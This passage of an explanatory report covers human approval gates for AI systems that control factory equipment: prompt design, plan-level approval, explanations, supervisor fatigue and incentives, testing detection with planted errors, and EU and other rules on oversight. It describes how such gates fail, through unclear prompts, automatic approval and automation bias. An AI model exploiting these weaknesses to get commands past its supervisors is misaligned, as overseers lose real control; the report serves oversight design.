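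In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. One prompt was a routine-looking request to run a setup script, but approving it would have run whatever code the script contained. Another displayed several lines of code that would replace one word in a file. In 80 reports, automatic approval contributed to the problem. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

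The researchers may well be right to conclude that such prompts drive people to allow everything, but the counts can't prove it. People rarely file a report when an agent works properly, so the 80 cases don't show how common automatic approval is or how often it ends badly. The reports also don't compare people who saw clear prompts with people who saw unclear ones.

A set-point change is easier to understand than a shell script, because most oven supervisors know roughly what a six-degree increase will do. The findings apply better to commands such as "load recipe 47" or "install program version 12", where a short name can stand for dozens of changes. For these commands, the request should list every value that will change.

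The researchers' remedy is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it needed fewer user interactions and succeeded as often as before. Plants can handle changes to recipes, schedules and control programs the same way, because these do not affect production until someone loads them. For a set-point, the nearest equivalent is a forecast from a digital twin. The forecast is less reliable than a list of changed files because it only predicts how the oven will respond, while the list shows changes already made in the separate copy.

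### Approving a plan or a range once

A supervisor could also approve a plan that covers many commands. For example, the AI system might ask permission to keep the oven between 182 and 188 °C from 10:00 until noon, changing the temperature by at most 2 °C every ten minutes, while humidity stays above 60%. The supervisor would then make one decision instead of up to 12.

People may scrutinise plans more closely, since Anthropic's coding users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. A plan comes before the work starts, when time pressure is often lower, and it shows where a series of small steps will lead. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) focused their supervision on planning, and a few had one AI model criticise another's plan before they approved it.

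But if a faulty humidity sensor has misled the AI system, one careless approval lets through all 12 steps. Suppose a supervisor approving each step had a 13.6% chance of noticing the fault each time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. If those chances were independent, the supervisor would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.864¹²) of noticing it at least once. In practice they would not be independent, because the same false reading would appear each time, and some wrong commands would already have run by the time the supervisor noticed the fault. Approving each step therefore gives some extra protection, but much less than one would expect from the 83% figure.

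People may also assume that the system will stick to the plan, as developers did in interviews reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). A plant should not rely on this. Software outside the AI system can turn the plan into limits on value, step size and time, and can cancel the approval if the product changes or humidity drops below 60%.

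A second, later check can catch problems that weren't apparent in the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished changes. At the oven, the later check could be a hardness test on panels from the first half hour. If they fail, the rest of the plan would be put on hold.

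Letting people edit a plan can make it worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as everyday assistants, found that involving users in planning lowered the quality of plans that were perfect but improved one that contained an error. A supervisor's changes to an oven plan should therefore pass the same automatic checks as the original.

Setting rules in advance has also produced disappointing results. In an experiment by Yan, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, before supervising an AI assistant. They blocked about 40% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with about 60% among people who set no rules and judged every action. Few of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because of "allow" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions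 that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so the reason for the weaker result is unclear. The experiment suggests that plant supervisors asked to write their own rules may not settle many decisions in advance. Engineers who have tested the process are better placed to set the ranges.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can help a supervisor find an error, or it can make a wrong command sound right. No experiment seems to have tested which effect explanations have on operators of industrial processes. In the closest study, a plant simulation by Abbas and colleagues, the AI system gave one group both advice and the root cause of the predicted fault and gave the other group neither, so the results cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

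Hossain and colleagues cite two experiments from outside industry. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with AI help and found that explanations could reduce the acceptance of wrong answers when they made answers much easier to check.

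The two results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on how easily people can check it. The oven supervisor can verify "Humidity is 68%, and the second sensor reads 66%" in seconds, but not "94% confidence" or a fluent paragraph about paint chemistry. When Xia's agent wrongly reversed a conveyor, its only explanation was a guess that this might clear a jam. A supervisor would have had a better chance of spotting the mistake if the request had read "the part has not moved for 20 seconds, and no sensor shows a jam."

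Even a checkable explanation can mislead if it leaves out the fact that matters. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they call for tests with deliberately wrong summaries. A plant could show supervisors half of its planted errors with a reason and half without, then compare how many errors they reject in each half.

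Mitchell and colleagues suggest making the supervisor do some of the reasoning, for instance by asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a serious decision. Such a question could suit a mould change, which can wait a few minutes, but answering it would take up much of the three minutes available at the oven. A related idea is to record the supervisor's answer before showing the AI's, which has had mixed results so far.

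### The supervisor's working conditions

A good request achieves little if the supervisor is on the phone when it arrives. Mitchell and colleagues propose working arrangements for people who oversee AI agents, including breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They draw on automation research but have not tested the arrangements at an approval gate.

Protected time matters more for keeping a reviewer available than for covering the total hours of work. Six requests an hour at 33 seconds each take just over three minutes, which rarely justifies a full-time reviewer. But during a start-up or product change, when alarms and requests arrive together, one person could handle the alarms while another handles the requests. On a night shift with one operator, the plant could instead limit the AI system to a narrower range.

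Rotating supervisors is most useful when they have to notice something in time. The decline after half an hour in Mackworth's experiment is a reason to keep turns short when commands run unless the supervisor stops them. Requests that stay on the screen may allow longer turns, but there is no tested turn length for either case. Each handover also loses knowledge, so the incoming supervisor needs a list of open requests, recent refusals and recent repairs, such as the new burner nozzle.

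The second person who approves a rare and serious command, such as a mould change, must know the machine and be free to disagree with the first supervisor. A shift engineer who hears the request read out over the phone is a weak check, because the first supervisor has chosen what to mention. Sending the engineer the full request without the first supervisor's answer would be better.

A supervisor also needs the authority to refuse without being penalised for lost output. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that time pressure affected how closely they checked an agent's work. A line lead whose bonus depends on panels per shift has a similar reason to approve a command that keeps the line moving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and giving the decision to someone who does not benefit from approval. If a small plant has nobody else, it can at least exclude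 output lost to refusals from the shift's results. Managers should still ask for a reason for each refusal, since refusing everything would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid blame.

Manual practice keeps supervisors able to judge commands, but it can make the plant run less efficiently. Suppose five operators at a plant like Yokkaichi each ran the distillation column by hand for one of the month's 90 shifts. If the AI system really uses 40% less steam than manual control, those five shifts would raise the month's steam use by about 4%. A simulator avoids the extra steam use and lets supervisors practise rare faults, but they learn only the behaviour its designers included.

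### How a plant can test its own gate

Planted errors give the most direct measure of the detection rate. In a plant, adding an extra request is safer than disguising a real one, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, because refusing a disguised request could hold up a command the oven needs. The test software should have no connection to the PLC. It should reveal the test as soon as the supervisor answers, because a supervisor who approved 192 °C might otherwise start adjusting other equipment to match. Tests should also pause during an upset, although they then measure performance only under calmer conditions.

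Two engineers, using only the information the supervisor has, should agree that each planted request is wrong. The requests should include several types of error, such as a reversed sign, a temperature meant for the previous product and a command based on a sensor that disagrees with its neighbour. A supervisor might catch nearly all of the first type and none of the last, and a combined detection rate would hide that difference.

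Supervisors should know that the plant runs such tests, but not when. The tests may also improve attention, as bursts of frequent targets did in search experiments, so the detection rate could fall again once the tests stop.

Small samples give only a rough estimate. If p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96, a standard 95% interval is:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

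If the supervisor catches 16 of 20 inserted errors, the interval for the detection rate runs from 58% to 92%, so the supervisor may be missing anywhere from 8% to 42% of wrong commands. The next table shows how the interval narrows if the detection rate stays at 80% and the plant inserts one error in each of three daily shifts.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Duration of the test |
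|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 1 week |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 2½ weeks |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 5 weeks |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 19 weeks |

Comparing detection rates between parts of a shift takes longer. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of planted errors in the first half and 60% in the second. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference, a plant needs about 80 planted errors in each half, or nearly eight weeks of tests. The plant should also log how many requests came before each planted error, since the decline among Anthropic's testers was linked to the number of prompts.

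Comparing individual supervisors is even harder. If two supervisors who both catch 80% of errors in the long run each take 20 tests, their scores will differ by three or more about one time in three, so a manager who ranked them on those scores would often be ranking them by chance.

Ordinary logs show signs of trouble sooner but less directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people take to review requests, how often they overrule the AI system, and whether they look for more evidence when the stakes rise. Each measure can also change for harmless reasons.

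| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same | The supervisor has learned the layout |
| Share of expired requests | Rises at certain hours | The process recovered before anyone needed to answer |
| Refusals later judged right | Few of them were right | Engineers knew things the supervisor could not have known |
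| Extra evidence opened | None, even for serious commands | The request already shows it |

Engineers can judge refusals by reviewing a random sample each month, using product tests, a simulation or the results of similar commands that did run. They should first decide whether each refusal was reasonable given what the screen showed, then look at what happened. Some cases will stay undecided, and the plant should count these separately, not as correct refusals.

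These measures are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may adapt to them. If managers reward long review times, a supervisor can leave the request open while doing something else. Grouping results by hour, type of error or screen design, rather than by supervisor, is usually enough to show what needs fixing, and it makes it harder for managers to use a small, noisy sample in someone's pay review.

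## What do laws and official guidance require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main official guidance on AI in industrial control requires a person to approve every control command. Both call for people to be able to understand, overrule and stop the AI system. How much of this is binding depends on the country, the equipment and whether a failure of the AI system could hurt someone.

### The joint agency guidance

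The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including Australia's ASD. The nine agencies are from seven countries. The guidance is addressed to operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems. A company that paints steel panels is outside that audience, but it uses much the same control equipment.

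The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice, which is a reason not to rely on approval by exception. They also want a person to step in at certain points when AI updates control logic. On the moulding line, the software could hold a new ejector program for a person to review only if the program exceeded a force limit, if a second position sensor disagreed with the first, or if the machine was about to restart.

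Every process that uses AI also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to set thresholds in advance at which the plant stops using the AI system, for example when its accuracy drops. The fallback works only if someone keeps the old controller tuned and operators keep practicing manual control, and the guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills.

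The strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety, so the warning seems to allow a language model to propose a paint temperature if an interlock prevents a fire, but not to decide whether to vent a reactor. It probably also applies to a language model that is the only reviewer of commands that could injure someone.

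The agencies give "latency limitations" as a reason for keeping a human in the loop, which is puzzling because human review adds delay. In the paint-oven example, the AI system computed its command in two seconds and the whole approval took 100 seconds. Elsewhere, the agencies note that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control and that cloud connections can add delay. They may therefore mean that a slow AI system should advise people while the PLC keeps running the fast loop without waiting for a person.

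The agencies also prefer network designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. This works for a system that only recommends settings, but one that writes set-points must be able to send commands into the control network. An approval gate could allow this by admitting one approved command at a time.

The guidance is voluntary and states that it imposes no requirements.

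### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act sets binding duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended to July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
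- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use its output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

The company that supplies the system (the provider) must design it so that people can do these things. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Since lawmakers required prior approval in that case, they evidently chose not to require it for machines. Approval by consent is one way to give people control, but approval by exception may be enough where the risk is low and there is time to intervene.

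An approval gate alone would not satisfy the article, because it lets a supervisor refuse the next command but doesn't stop an oven that is already overheating. The halt must also end in a safe state, which for the moulding machine means cooling the barrel as well as stopping the mould.

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological effect, automation bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness may not help much, since experts show the same bias and practice alone does not cure complacency. A provider could perhaps meet the wording with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier examine the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, the companies that use the systems, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. At an approval gate, the deployer controls many of the likely causes of bias, including the number of requests, the length of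 shifts and the production targets.

Regulators would also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, with tests of how people perform, which take more resources. A checklist could confirm that the oven's screen has a "reject" button, but only a test with planted errors could show whether supervisors use it when they should.

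### When an industrial AI system counts as high-risk

Most factory equipment can become high-risk only through EU product law, under two conditions. The AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body helps check that it meets the legal requirements.

An AI system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified which purposes count in July 2026. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience have no safety function, but they can still be safety components if their failure endangers people or property.

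The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a malfunction could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide. Malfunctions include wrong outputs, gradual drift and late responses. The danger has to be more than theoretical. An oven fire is clearly a danger, but a batch of soft paint probably is not, because purely financial loss does not count.

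If the example depends on the appliance's design, an interlock could have legal as well as practical value. When an independent cut-out shuts off the gas regardless of what the AI system commands, a failure of the AI system may no longer endanger anyone.

This reading is plausible but not settled. The Commission published the draft in May, before the Omnibus became law, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that the guidelines create no new obligations. The Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

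The second condition excludes many industrial systems because manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The new Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess a short list of products, including safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether a model that engineers train once and then freeze counts as self-evolving.

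AI systems can also be high-risk because of how people use them, regardless of the product. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, lists critical infrastructure and employment among the areas covered. The employment category includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a tool that scores each supervisor's attention at the gate might be high-risk even if the AI system that runs the oven is not.

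The table applies these tests to four hypothetical systems. The answers are interpretations, and a small change in design could alter them.

| AI system | Safety component? | Independent assessment? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint-oven optimiser with an independent gas cut-out | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| The same optimiser where a wrong command could start a fire | Yes, because of its failure | Probably not, because it performs no safety function | Probably not |
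| Machine-learning camera that stops a robot when a person approaches | Yes, because of its purpose | Yes, if its behaviour is self-evolving | Yes, if it needs the assessment |
| AI safety component in a public water supply | Yes | Not a condition for critical infrastructure | Yes |

The second row seems odd because the optimiser is dangerous but probably not classed as high-risk. The oven's manufacturer would still have to deal with the fire hazard under machinery law.

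### New dates and a separate route for machinery

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
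| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties start for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery must apply by this date |

A provider that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new duties. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, so a supplier that retrains its AI model every few months could face disputes over which version counts as a new design.

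The bigger change for manufacturers is that, under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Article 14, for example, no longer directly covers AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of a machine. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. It must also carry over the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

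Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission does not have to carry this article over, so for machinery, a factory's duties towards its supervisors may continue to come mainly from workplace-safety law.

Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres did not move with machinery. So a high-risk AI system in a chemical plant's pressure equipment could fall directly under Article 14, while a similar system on a packing line would fall under the Machinery Regulation.

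### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions records that a correction moved the date from 14 January. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old law and the new one. The Omnibus amended three of the regulation's articles but did not change its start date.

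Under the regulation, software can be a safety component. The regulation also sets specific requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions. A manufacturer could meet the requirement on task and movement space with fixed limits in the PLC, without an approval gate.

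A factory can legally become a manufacturer by building a machine for its own use. It can also take on a manufacturer's duties by substantially modifying a machine, whether physically or digitally. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for extra protection, such as a new guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls.

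Adding an AI optimiser to an old oven is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. If the optimiser works within the oven's original limits and the existing cut-out still gives enough protection, the factory has a good argument that the modification is not substantial. If higher temperatures require a new cut-out and changes to the safety controls, the factory may have to assess the modified oven as if it were the manufacturer.

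Manufacturers will have to start without standards written for AI under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the essential health and safety requirements apply even though these standards are not yet available. In the meantime, the Omnibus lets manufacturers of high-risk machinery use standards adopted under the AI Act.

### How functional-safety standards treat a human response

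Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 adapts that standard for process plants. Regulators often use both as benchmarks for good engineering, though neither is itself a law.

Both standards allow a person to be part of a safety function if engineers include the person's reliability in the calculation. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, covers functions that fail between once in 100 and once in 10 times the plant needs them.

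Suppose an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and a plant adds an approval gate in front of it. With HSE's planning figure of one failure in ten for an operator's response, the shutdown would now fail with a probability of:

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109

The function would fail about one time in nine, which is too often even for SIL 1. Its risk reduction would drop from a factor of 100 to about 9.

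A gate could instead serve as protection against the AI system's own mistakes. If supervisors catch a share d of the dangerous commands, the gate reduces the risk by a factor of:

1 / (1 − d)

A detection rate of 90% gives a factor of 10, and 80% gives a factor of 5. The 13.6% rate Anthropic measured among software testers would give less than 1.2. To claim a factor of 10, a plant would need good evidence of a 90% detection rate, including for errors caused by faulty sensors.

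The standards are cautious about AI inside the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at every integrity level above the lowest. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts AI by how it is used and how well existing safety methods can verify it. One category covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and another covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. An oven optimiser with a fully independent cut-out would probably belong in the second. The report contains no binding requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, TS 22440.

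### The United States, China and Japan

In the United States, the 1992 federal process safety management rule covers sites with large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals, whether or not they use AI. It requires written operating limits and a formal review before changes to technology, equipment or procedures. Set-point changes that an AI system makes within the documented limits should seldom need a new review, but installing the system or widening its limits normally would. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary.

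China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they generally do not cover a factory that uses a language-model agent only internally. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) covers a Beijing industry conference that included a forum on testing the reliability of industrial AI agents, but the conference set no legal requirement.

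Japan has official guidance closer to the subject. A non-binding plant-safety guideline from its fire and disaster agency and two ministries gives plant owners and AI suppliers a method for deciding how reliable a machine-learning system has to be and for checking that it is. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI sets no fines for companies.

EU law has begun to mention AI agents by name. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the entry adds no rule on how people should supervise an agent.

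### What a manufacturer must show and what it may choose

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a machine in the EU must show that the machine is safe with the AI system running. Its risk assessment must cover what the AI system could make the machine do, including when a sensor fails or a command arrives late. If the AI system is high-risk, the company must also show by August 2028 that people can understand, override and stop it. Workplace-safety law separately requires a factory that uses the machine to give its staff safe equipment and adequate training.

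The company may choose between approval by consent and approval by exception, let some commands run without review, and decide how to sort commands into tiers and where to set the threshold for flagging. It must justify each choice based on the risk. For example, it can easily defend letting the AI system adjust the oven between 182 and 188 °C without review if tests cover that range and a cut-out prevents a fire. Letting the system restart a machine that someone may be reaching into is much harder to defend.

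The evidence a company needs depends on which protection it relies on. An engineer can test a gas cut-out in an afternoon by simulating an excessive temperature. The company would need to plant errors for weeks to show that supervisors catch 90% of dangerous commands, and it might have to repeat the test after changing the screen, the staff or the AI model. Where people could be hurt, an interlock is therefore usually easier to justify than an approval gate.

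An approval log alone is weak evidence that oversight is effective. Stronger evidence would include the share of planted errors that supervisors caught in tests, the share of requests they answered in time, and a record of what each supervisor could see on the screen. The joint guidance also advises giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.
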